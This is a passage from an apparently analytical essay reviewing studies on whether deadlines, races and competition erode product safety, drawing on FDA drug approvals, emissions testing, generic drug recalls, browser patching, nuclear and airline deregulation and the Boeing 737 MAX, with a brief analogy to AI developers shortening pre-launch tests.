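The 75% recovery is therefore reassuring only about work that people can check and redo before it does much damage. A protein structure stays useful for decades, so correcting it four years later preserves much of its value. A safety test before a launch mainly protects people who would otherwise be harmed soon afterwards, so a better test four years later would come too late for them.

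## Whether less time for testing harms users

The rushed protein structures that Hill and Stein studied wasted other scientists' time but did not injure anyone directly. Medicines can injure people directly, and they are the best-documented case because regulators record each drug's approval date and then collect reports of side effects for years. Researchers can therefore check whether drugs that got less time for testing or review later harmed more patients.

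Testing time can shrink because a rival may be about to launch and each week of delay loses sales, because a law or habit sets a deadline, or because a more efficient process answers the same questions in fewer weeks. Only the first is a race. Studies of deadlines can still show the effects of lost time, since a reviewer who skips a meeting misses the same information whether the reason is a deadline or a rival. But these studies can't show whether rivals cause anyone to cut testing time.

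A company can shorten testing without learning less from it. Suppose two companies each finish a drug trial six months early. One recruited its patients faster by using twice as many hospitals, and the other stopped monitoring its patients sooner. Only the second company knows less about its drug as a result.

### Approvals just before a legal deadline

Until 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale in the US, had no time limit for its reviews, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. If it missed that target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. The deadline was 6 months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing ones, and 12 months for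 the rest, later cut to 10.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals clustered just before these deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems once on sale. FDA officials disputed the findings in the same journal. A 2017 study by Schick and colleagues, including two of the same critics, also challenged the findings.

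In a second study covering a longer period, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first looked at timing. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did. This shift is hard to explain except as a response to the deadline.

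They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, 337 in all. The drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had about 70% more safety alerts. The estimates are imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio runs from about 1.5 to more than 30, so the data are much better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

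The drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier from the start, for example because reviewers took longest over the ones that worried them. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience, but they could not observe reviewers' doubts. However, if slow reviews were simply a sign of worrying drugs, the drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most problems, and those drugs were in the comparison group, which had fewer. The researchers also got similar results when they compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed.

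An extra month could protect patients even if the FDA would have approved the drug anyway, because the FDA also decides which doses to allow and which dangers the label must mention. It usually settles the label at the end of a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications, and inspectors found that the deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisers before approving a drug once it had deadlines to meet. They found weaker evidence that it consulted them least about drugs approved just before a deadline.

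The deadlines gave FDA managers a reason to accept this risk. A late review is obvious immediately, but it may take years to discover that a rushed approval was a mistake, and longer to establish that the rush caused it.

A separate study led by researchers at Yale supports the main finding. Drug Discovery & Development's *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* reports that drugs approved near the deadline were more likely to have a safety problem flagged later. None of this work shows that the deadlines did more harm than good. Faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues did not measure that benefit.

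### Approvals before year-ends and holidays

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined drug approvals in the US, the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 to the mid-2010s. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the US and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8.5% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

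Formal targets can't easily explain this, because regulators in different countries have different time limits and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months of the same year. The difference was similar in the US and the EU, although the US estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the US, drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reports. Drugs approved in unusually busy Decembers had even more.

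Cohen and colleagues checked whether the December drugs had been different from the start. The drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, and adjusting for market size and US priority status did not remove the difference in adverse effects. Drugs whose deadlines fell in December also had no more adverse effects than others, regardless of when the FDA actually approved them. This suggests that companies were not timing their applications so that their weakest drugs came up for review in a hectic December.

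These checks make haste a more convincing explanation here than in the studies of legal deadlines, since there is no obvious reason why drugs whose reviews ended before a holiday would be inherently more dangerous. The safety data are weaker, though, because a report of an adverse effect records only a suspicion that a drug caused it, and many adverse effects go unreported. Widely used drugs also collect more reports, so it matters that the US result held after adjusting for market size.

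Cohen and colleagues used the 20% figure to estimate the number of deaths from rushed reviews. The US and EU together approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months averaged about 1,200 reports each. An extra 20% comes to roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the estimate was as high as 9,000. Even the lower estimate is only a rough guide to the possible harm, because it is based on the assumption that the drugs caused all the extra reported deaths and that slower reviews would have prevented them. Cohen and colleagues also point out that hasty approval could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

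### Faster trials under the Breakthrough programme

In 2012, Congress tried a different way of saving time by creating the Breakthrough Therapy Designation. A company can apply for it if early evidence suggests its drug is much better than existing treatments for a serious condition. Senior FDA officials then advise the company on how to design its remaining trials, including which patients to study and which results to measure, but the legal standard for approval stays the same.

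Breakthrough drugs are unusual, and more than half of those approved by 2018 were for cancer, so comparing them directly with other drugs would be misleading. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared 60 breakthrough drugs with 23 older drugs that would probably have qualified if the programme had existed. They also measured how development times and safety had changed for similar drugs without the designation, to avoid attributing general trends to the programme.

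Chandra and colleagues found that the programme shortened late-stage development, from the start of Phase III trials to the application for approval, by 23%, but did not detectably shorten the FDA's review. Companies with little experience of getting drugs approved saved more time in Phase III than experienced ones, as we would expect if advice from officials helped them avoid mistakes. But when development was timed from the start of Phase II, experienced companies saved at least as much time.

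Simpler trials may account for some of the time saved. The programme made Phase III trials 45 percentage points less likely to be double-blind, a design in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. It also made them 16 points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, though this estimate is less certain. The trials did not become detectably smaller.

Chandra and colleagues argue that simpler trials can be appropriate. If a cancer almost never shrinks without treatment, researchers may not need an untreated group to tell that a drug is working, and it can be unethical to withhold the drug from dying patients. But a comparison group also helps separate a drug's side effects from the symptoms of the disease. A study described by Offord in *Questions Raised About “Breakthrough” Therapies’ Clinical Support* found that the FDA had approved breakthrough drugs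 on weaker trial evidence than other drugs.

Chandra and colleagues measured safety by dividing each drug's adverse-event reports by a measure of how much patients used it. They found that the programme had no statistically significant effect on this rate. The table gives their estimates of the rate as a multiple of the rate expected without the programme. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

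| Time since approval | Estimated rate | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 5.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.1 times | 0.6 to 7.1 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 0.6 to 7.2 times |
| 5 months | 1.4 times | 0.5 to 4.0 times |
| 6 months | 0.9 times | 0.3 to 2.9 times |

Chandra and colleagues write that they can rule out increases of more than 20% a month, but their standard errors allow for much larger differences. Even at six months, where the estimate is most reassuring, the results are consistent with the programme nearly tripling the rate of reports or cutting it by two-thirds. The ranges are so wide because there were few breakthrough drugs, data on use were missing for many drugs, and the rate of reports varied greatly between drugs.

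The study could also have missed any danger that took longer than six months to appear. Chandra and colleagues stopped there because doctors often begin using a drug for other conditions later, which makes reports harder to interpret. But according to Drug Discovery & Development, the Yale-led study found that the FDA acted on safety problems a median of 4.2 years after approval. Most such problems would therefore emerge long after the six months Chandra and colleagues examined.

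*The Impact of Breakthrough Therapy Designation on Drug Safety* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Using 327 drugs approved between 2012 and 2019, it estimates that the designation led to 1,722 more serious adverse events per drug each year, 2.7 times the average for all the drugs. The studies may disagree largely because they counted different things. The 2025 study used yearly totals, which rise when more people take a drug even if it is no more dangerous for each of them. Chandra and colleagues also found an increase when they used totals. The rate per patient is a better measure of whether shorter trials made a drug more dangerous, but their estimate of that rate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

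The result also changed between versions of the research. An early version, *Regulatory Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used a different comparison group and reported a slightly higher rate of adverse events among breakthrough drugs. It also reported that the FDA reviewed these drugs nearly four months faster, an effect that does not appear in the later version. One of the four researchers works for the FDA, which runs the programme.

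Precautions after launch may make up for some of what shorter trials miss. The FDA can require a company to carry out a safety plan for a drug it sells. Gies College of Business (2026) reports that breakthrough drugs with such plans had about 875 fewer serious adverse events a year, roughly half the gap found in the 2025 study. Boxed warnings had no statistically significant effect. The plans may have made the drugs safer to use or led fewer people to take them, and yearly totals aren't enough to tell which.

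### When companies push on after a delay

Delays could also lead a company to launch a worse product. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied more than 10,000 drug projects in which a company had finished one phase of trials and had to decide whether to pay for the next. On average, a phase ended nearly a year later than planned. Companies dropped about 30% of projects at this point, but they were less likely to drop the late ones. A delay one standard deviation longer reduced the chance that a company dropped the project by about four percentage points.

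Guenzel and Liu found no link between delays and how much companies had experimented with doses, how good the drug looked on independent measures, or how much the companies expected to sell. This makes it less likely that delays were a sign of a better drug, for example because the company had used the extra time to find a better dose. Delays caused by crowding at the hospitals running the trials, which has little to do with the drug itself, had a similar effect.

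Guedj and Scharfstein found that companies with only one or two drugs were reluctant to give them up. That can't explain this pattern, because the companies in the Guenzel and Liu data had 136 projects on average. The effect of a delay was about twice as strong if the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the phase, which suggests that executives dislike abandoning projects they started. An earlier version of the study also found that companies were less likely to drop a drug if changes in exchange rates had made its foreign trials more expensive.

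The additional drugs that reached the market because of delays had slightly more adverse events, but the difference was not statistically significant. Delays also made companies more likely to bring out drugs for diseases with few or no other treatments, so some patients may have benefited.

Like those Guedj and Scharfstein studied, these companies paid for more testing, so the small difference in safety is weak evidence about what happens when a company cuts its tests short. The study does show that a company can spend more time on a product without deciding more carefully whether to continue with it.

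### Which saved time did harm

Cutting time seems to do the most harm in the last few weeks of a review, when the FDA settles a drug's doses and warnings. Those weeks are a tiny part of a process that usually takes more than ten years, so the share of time saved is a poor guide to the harm done. A company could save two years without harm by choosing its trial sites better, but a regulator that skips a discussion of side effects to save two weeks could miss something important. An AI developer that shortens its tests just before a launch is also cutting time from a final check.

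Saving time through better planning should be much safer than saving it by giving up evidence. If officials tell a company in advance which measurements they will accept, it can avoid running a trial that it would have to repeat. But the Breakthrough programme probably saved time in both ways, because its trials less often used blinding and random assignment. Nobody has measured how much each contributed to the 23%. So although the programme is good evidence that development can go faster, it is only weak evidence that it can do so safely.

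In the studies of legal deadlines and year-ends, the regulator rushed its review after the company had finished its trials, which weakened an outside check on the company's work. The FDA earns nothing from a drug's sales, so the results suggest that haste can make decisions worse even without a profit motive. They don't show that a company with a rival would choose to cut its own testing, since no company in these studies faced that choice. Guenzel and Liu did study companies' own decisions, but those companies still had to convince the FDA before they could sell their drugs.

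## When competition reduces safety and when it improves it

Unlike drug companies, many firms can sell a product without a regulator's approval, so how careful they are depends largely on what their customers notice and who gets hurt. Premise 4 of the corner-cutting argument is that competition damages safety more than other qualities, because buyers often can't check how safe a product is or because the harm falls on outsiders.

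A product can have one of these problems without the other. A patient can't tell whether a factory kept its equipment clean, but a contaminated tablet harms only the patient who takes it. Better information would protect the patient, who would refuse the tablet. The owner of a loud motorcycle already knows how loud it is, so better information wouldn't protect the neighbours from the noise.

The research on this premise is about competition in general, not races. It mostly compares firms that have many rivals with firms that have few, or an industry before and after a government opened it to competition. The studies can show how rivalry affects safety, but not how safety changes when firms also have to finish first.

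### Customers who want a lenient test

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, licenses private garages to carry it out, and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

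Garages passed a larger share of cars when they had more rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so a garage with one more rival passes about one in every 100 cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

Cars in busy districts may be in better condition, so a high pass rate does not prove cheating. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the area, but their best evidence comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but the car's self-checks are then incomplete until it has been driven for a while. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing faults works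 better on the older ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It also had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

Another check uses facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and power companies, and so have no customers to lose. As Bennett and colleagues expected, these facilities did not pass more vehicles when they had more neighbours. But the estimates imply that their pass rate was about 0.8 points lower for each additional neighbour. Competition can't explain that, so areas with more facilities probably differ in some way that the adjustments don't account for.

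Each extra rival increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom. However, a new garage with no rivals nearby was stricter than an established one by about a percentage point. On these estimates, newcomers were more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and few garages have that many.

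To catch cheating garages, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The audits probably missed a lot, since earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The harm here is external, because it falls on everyone who breathes the exhaust, but quality is not hidden, because the drivers know what they are getting.

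### Faults that buyers can't see

Nitrogen oxides from car exhausts damage other people's lungs, and a buyer has almost no way to measure them. Reducing them costs money and tends to make engines less efficient, so a carmaker can compete on price and performance by cheating on emissions. Hu, Chopra and Chen (2017), in *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non-compliance*, studied the emissions of 148,837 vehicles from 42 carmakers on European roads. Carmakers whose buyers had more alternatives broke emissions limits more often.

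Tighter limits seem to have mattered more than competition. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes an earlier version of the research, in which each 1% tightening of the standard raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, almost twice the combined effect of the competition measures. Chopra attributes this to stricter standards costing more to meet while the penalty for cheating stays the same. The carmakers did cut emissions on expensive models, whose profits covered the cost, and on low-powered ones, whose buyers cared less about acceleration.

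Hu and colleagues used regression discontinuity to isolate the effect of tighter standards. No similar cutoff separates carmakers with many rivals from those with few, so the study's evidence about competition is weaker. Non-compliance also differs from pollution. A car that emits 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre breaks a limit of 180 but not one of 250, so a tighter limit can increase non-compliance without increasing pollution.

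Carmakers have also polluted more by agreeing not to compete. Some diesel cars spray a fluid into the exhaust that helps turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The system needs a lot of fluid, and a larger tank takes up luggage space that buyers value. In 2021, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen settled a European Commission case for a total of €875 million over an agreement to limit competition on how well these systems cleaned the exhaust. *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies the case using a model in which firms earn more by polluting more and expect smaller penalties if they do it together. Regulators may hesitate to punish several of a country's largest employers at once. So an agreement between rivals can increase the harm to other people if the rivals agree to do less to prevent it.

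Buyers can't easily judge the quality of a generic drug, and a faulty one does little harm to people who don't take it. A generic drug maker must show that its version acts the same way in the body as the original, but has some freedom over how to manufacture it and train staff. *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018) describes a study by Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball and Rachna Shah of 939 drug recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014. More competition was associated with more recalls for serious faults, which can injure or kill patients, but fewer recalls for minor faults, such as small labelling errors.

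Managers have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug but more choice about a minor fault. If competition had only made manufacturing worse, both kinds of recall should have become more common. Wowak and colleagues therefore suspect that managers under competitive pressure were overlooking minor problems. Counting only minor recalls would suggest that competition had improved the drugs. Judging a company's safety by the number of problems it chooses to report can mislead in the same way. The link between competition and serious recalls is still a correlation. For example, drugs that attract many makers tend to be widely used, and wide use makes it more likely that somebody notices a fault.

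### Keeping test results from rivals

Competition can also lead companies to hide flaws in their products. Years before Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, it had trial results showing that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. It withheld the results because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Pfizer's rival drug, Celebrex. By the time of the withdrawal, 80 million patients had used Vioxx.

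In *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, Kao (2022) looked for this pattern across the drug industry, using 147,413 pairings of a clinical trial with a disease it covered. A 2007 US law generally requires sponsors to report results within a year, but they reported within two years in only about 30% of cases. When the FDA approved a promising rival drug for the same disease, companies became 13% less likely to report. Companies find it hard to predict exactly when the FDA will approve a rival's drug, so it is less likely that something else caused the change. Competition also had less effect on trials with public funding, whose sponsors have less profit at stake.

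Companies withheld the results of good projects as well as bad ones. Kao argues that they wanted to stop rivals from learning from their research or using published results to challenge their patents. Competition also made companies less likely to use the most informative trial designs, which Kao identified by features such as random assignment and blinding. Unlike secrecy, a weaker design leaves the company itself knowing less about its drug.

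Companies that broke the law on reporting trial results faced almost no risk. The FDA could fine them $10,000 a day, but until April 2021 it had never publicly threatened to do so. HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* (2025) also blames weak enforcement for unreported results, and says competition makes companies less likely to report unless they are leaders in their field.

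Other research partly contradicts this. According to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025), competition led companies to comply with the reporting rules faster, but also to make bigger changes to their trials' stated objectives. Changing the objective can make a disappointing trial look like a success. A company under pressure might therefore publish sooner but reveal less, which a regulator that checked only the publication date would miss.

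### Free browsers and slow patches

The time a software maker takes to patch a security flaw is a rough measure of care, because its users remain exposed until the patch is released. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that makers released patches faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when more companies in other markets did. Part of this effect may have little to do with winning customers, because once one company patches a shared flaw, attackers can study the patch and use the flaw against everybody who has not yet fixed it.

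Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found the opposite among web browsers. Browsers are free, so their publishers compete only on quality. They earn money indirectly, mainly from search advertising, and earn more when they have more users. In Jo's model, each publisher still spends less on security as the number of publishers grows.

The model treats security as a contest for users. Some users are loyal and never switch, and the rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. If every publisher faces the same costs, each chooses a level of security equal to

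s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where n is the number of publishers, B is the share of users who are loyal, a is the revenue from each user, and φ sets the cost of security. The table shows how the result changes with n when nothing else does.

| Number of publishers | Security of each browser (two publishers = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 94 |
| 4 | 87 |
| 6 | 75 |
| 8 | 66 |

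In the model, a monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have nowhere else to go. A first rival gives it a reason to spend, because users can now leave. Each additional rival then reduces what a publisher gains from improving security, because the same improvement wins a smaller share of the market but costs just as much. Security falls even though anyone willing to switch can see how secure each browser is, so the decline doesn't depend on hidden quality, as it does in premise 4.

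Jo tested the model on 586 browser flaws that publishers patched between 2007 and 2016. The average patch took 100 days. Patches came about five days sooner when the market had one fewer publisher, with a wide margin of error from about one day to ten. This estimate is adjusted for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the publisher and a steady trend over time. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), covers 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same conclusion.

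The number of publishers ranged only from four to eight, so the data can't test what the model implies about monopolies. Because that number was the same for every browser at any given time, the five-day estimate comes from comparing different periods, and anything else that changed patching speed between them could distort it. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so this is largely a study of one company. Jo also had no data on flaws that publishers never patched, which would be the worst failures.

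Concentration depends on how few publishers share a market, and dominance on how large the biggest one is. Four publishers with a quarter of the users each form a concentrated market with no dominant publisher, while one of eight publishers can still have 60% of the users. In the model, a dominant publisher gains less from better security because it has many loyal users. Jo reports that dominance did slow patches and weakened the benefit of having fewer rivals.

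The evidence that dominance made patches slower is weaker than Jo suggests, and weaker than the modest evidence that fewer rivals made them faster. The results on dominance were statistically significant in only one of the two types of regression, and they depend on the number of publishers. In the simpler regression, a publisher with at least 40% of users took about a week longer than others to release a patch when there were four publishers, but was about 20 days faster when there were seven, which is close to the average number. Only about 76 of the flaws belonged to a publisher of that size.

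Public exposure had a much larger estimated effect than competition. Most of the flaws came from research programmes that warn the publisher privately and reveal the flaw after a set period, usually three to six months. Publishers patched flaws almost 50 days sooner when the details came out on schedule. This figure probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the programmes also reveal a flaw once a patch is available, so a fast patch can cause early disclosure.

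### Competition without a fall in safety

Electricity customers can't see how well a nuclear plant is run, and a serious accident would harm its neighbours whether or not they were customers. Around 2000, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. The reactors that faced competition had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced much more electricity. Hausman thinks safety and output both improved because cheap fuel made running reactors very profitable, so owners lost a lot of money when a fault caused a long shutdown.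 Regulated utilities had less to lose because their prices covered their costs.

The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this kind of study. The effect on unplanned reactor shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in a published comment. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results don't suggest that competition made the reactors less safe.

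These measures may be weak evidence about the risk of a disaster, which is the main danger. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer minor incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. This is reasonable, but an owner that wants to avoid shutdowns has the most reason to maintain the equipment that keeps the plant running. Backup equipment needed only in an emergency could decay for years without reducing sales.

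Airlines faced a similar change in 1978, when the US government let them choose their own fares and routes but kept its safety rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate*, the economist Nancy Rose found that accident rates up to 1986 were close to or slightly below what the earlier trend predicted. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found that airlines ran engines for longer between major overhauls, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down in flight. Some of the earlier overhauls may have been unnecessary, in which case dropping them was not corner-cutting.

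Financial trouble looks more dangerous than competition itself. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. Competition could therefore harm safety by reducing profits, even though accident rates stayed on trend overall. But accidents are expensive, so they could also have caused the lower profits. Nuclear plant owners might react similarly to financial trouble. Hausman warns that the owner of a plant about to close might skip some repairs because it has no future profits to protect.

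### Reputation, liability and inspection

Reputation restrains a firm only if people learn about its failures and can switch to a competitor. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) examines US medical device recalls between 2003 and 2015. After a recall, a firm took longer to release new versions of the affected product. Its rivals released minor innovations faster, including in related products. For example, Guidant recalled several implanted heart defibrillators in 2005 after some patients died. It did not submit another new model for approval for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted theirs in quick succession.

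A recall therefore hurts a firm beyond the expense of repairs, because its rivals use the time to get ahead. That gives every device maker a reason to prevent faults, and a stronger one if rivals are ready to take advantage. But Ball and colleagues measured new products, not safety, so their study doesn't show whether firms became more careful or whether hurrying made rivals' devices less safe. Reputational damage also comes only after something has gone wrong, which in Guidant's case meant after patients had died.

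An airline's loss of demand after an accident can be small and short-lived. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put this loss at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. They also note that crashes can kill people on the ground, who never chose the airline. Lost bookings don't compensate those people, so the law has to make the airline pay for harming them.

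Liability can fill that gap up to a point. Hausman points out that nuclear operators have limited liability for a catastrophe, so they would not pay for all of the damage. US law required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of accident cover when Dubin and Rothwell examined it in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987). If an owner can lose at most $660 million, a safety measure that cuts the damage from an accident from $10 billion to $5 billion saves the owner nothing. Liability therefore gives firms good reason to prevent moderate accidents but much less reason to limit the size of enormous ones.

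An inspector can act before anyone gets hurt. Hausman's explanation for the nuclear results depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because a plant with a hidden fault then risks losing sales. The quality of the inspectors also matters, though perhaps only slightly. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that US nuclear plants far from the regulator's regional offices tended to get less experienced inspectors. Doubling inspectors' experience raised staff scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

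### Which conditions explain the results

The table lists the conditions in seven of these industries. The entries are simplified, especially for enforcement, which nobody measured the same way across industries.

| Case | Could customers see the quality? | Who bears most of the harm? | How strong was enforcement? | What went with more competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Yes | Others | Weak | More lenient tests |
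| Car exhausts | No | Others | Weak | More cars over the limit |
| Generic drugs | No | Customers | Mixed | More serious recalls |
| Drug trial results | No | Customers | Very weak | Less reporting in most studies |
| Browser patches | Partly | Customers | None, but outsiders exposed flaws | Slower patches |
| Nuclear plants | No | Customers and others | Strong | No clear fall in safety |
| Airlines | Partly | Customers | Strong | No clear rise in accidents |

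Whether customers want safety matters more than whether they can see it. Drivers knew which garages were lenient, and tests got worse under competition. Drivers didn't want an honest test, so more information about garages would have helped them find the most lenient one. Hardly anyone outside a nuclear plant can judge how safe it is, yet competition did no visible damage to safety there.

Knowing who bears the harm doesn't help much either in predicting whether competition will reduce safety. Serious recalls of generic drugs rose with competition, even though unsafe drugs endangered the makers' own customers. This counts against the idea that a firm will protect the people who pay it. A patient who falls ill may never learn that a badly made tablet was the cause, in which case the maker loses no business.

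Enforcement is the explanation that best fits these cases. In both industries where safety held up, inspectors could stop a firm from operating, so a lapse could quickly cost it a lot of money. Garages, carmakers and companies that hid trial results faced little risk of such a loss. On this reading, hidden quality and external harm are dangerous because they reduce what a firm loses by being careless, and a good inspector can increase that loss. Competition may then improve safety by giving firms more to lose from a shutdown. Strict rules are not enough by themselves, as the carmakers' response to tighter limits suggests.

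Seven cases are too few to settle the question, and nuclear plants and airlines have more in common than strong enforcement. Their worst failures make news worldwide, and both industries had been regulated for safety for decades before they faced competition. None of the studies compares similar firms under strong and weak liability, so the case for liability's effect here is mostly theoretical.

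Two cases don't fit this pattern. Outsiders looked for flaws in browsers and users would suffer from them, yet publishers patched more slowly when they had more rivals. Arora and colleagues found that rivals sped up patches in software more broadly, but the two studies define competition differently. Arora and colleagues counted companies that shared a flaw, while Jo counted every significant browser. The German carmakers are harder to reconcile with premise 4, because the harm to outsiders grew when the firms stopped competing. Weak enforcement can explain why they got away with it, but if the premise held, their cars should have become cleaner once competition eased.

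## What accidents in product races can and cannot show

Studies of whole industries can show whether safety tends to fall as competition grows, but they rarely show how a manager's worry about a rival leads the company to omit a safeguard. Accident inquiries sometimes do, because investigators read the company's emails and question its engineers. The most detailed example is the inquiry into the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

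Accidents can't show how often racing causes harm, because people select these cases for having ended badly. Suppose an industry launches 1,000 products, 800 of them in a race against a rival, and 1% of products cause a serious accident whether or not they were in a race. Eight of the ten accidents will then follow a race, even though racing made no difference. To find this out, a researcher would also have to count the 792 races that ended safely, which nobody investigates.

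Inquiries also turn up details that look worse in hindsight. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the plane's first flight. Managers of many safe products have probably done something similar, though the clock seems sinister after 346 deaths. A case is more informative if we know what the rival did, which safety step the company then left out, and what connects the two. It also helps to know how the rival fared, since it was in the same race.

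### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 airliner with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month inquiry, describes Boeing's response at length. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he didn't expect the company to put new engines on the 737. He thought it should probably build a completely new small plane towards the end of the decade.

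That spring, according to a New York Times report on which the committee relies, the chief executive of American Airlines phoned his counterpart at Boeing. American, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 Airbus planes and committed to 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, which Boeing had by then decided to offer. Boeing formally announced the 737 MAX in August. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with about $10 billion for a new plane.

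Boeing reversed its plan within seven months because of a rival's launch and the threatened loss of a customer, which is a clear case of racing behaviour. The reversal alone doesn't amount to corner-cutting, because a company can safely put new engines on an old plane.

Simulator training was the safety step that Boeing left out. The company promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. In December 2011, it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. According to the committee, Boeing could eventually have owed nearly $400 million. Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020, Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and only three MAX simulators.

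The bigger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. A Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 crashed after this sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

Boeing had evidence of the danger. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the plane.

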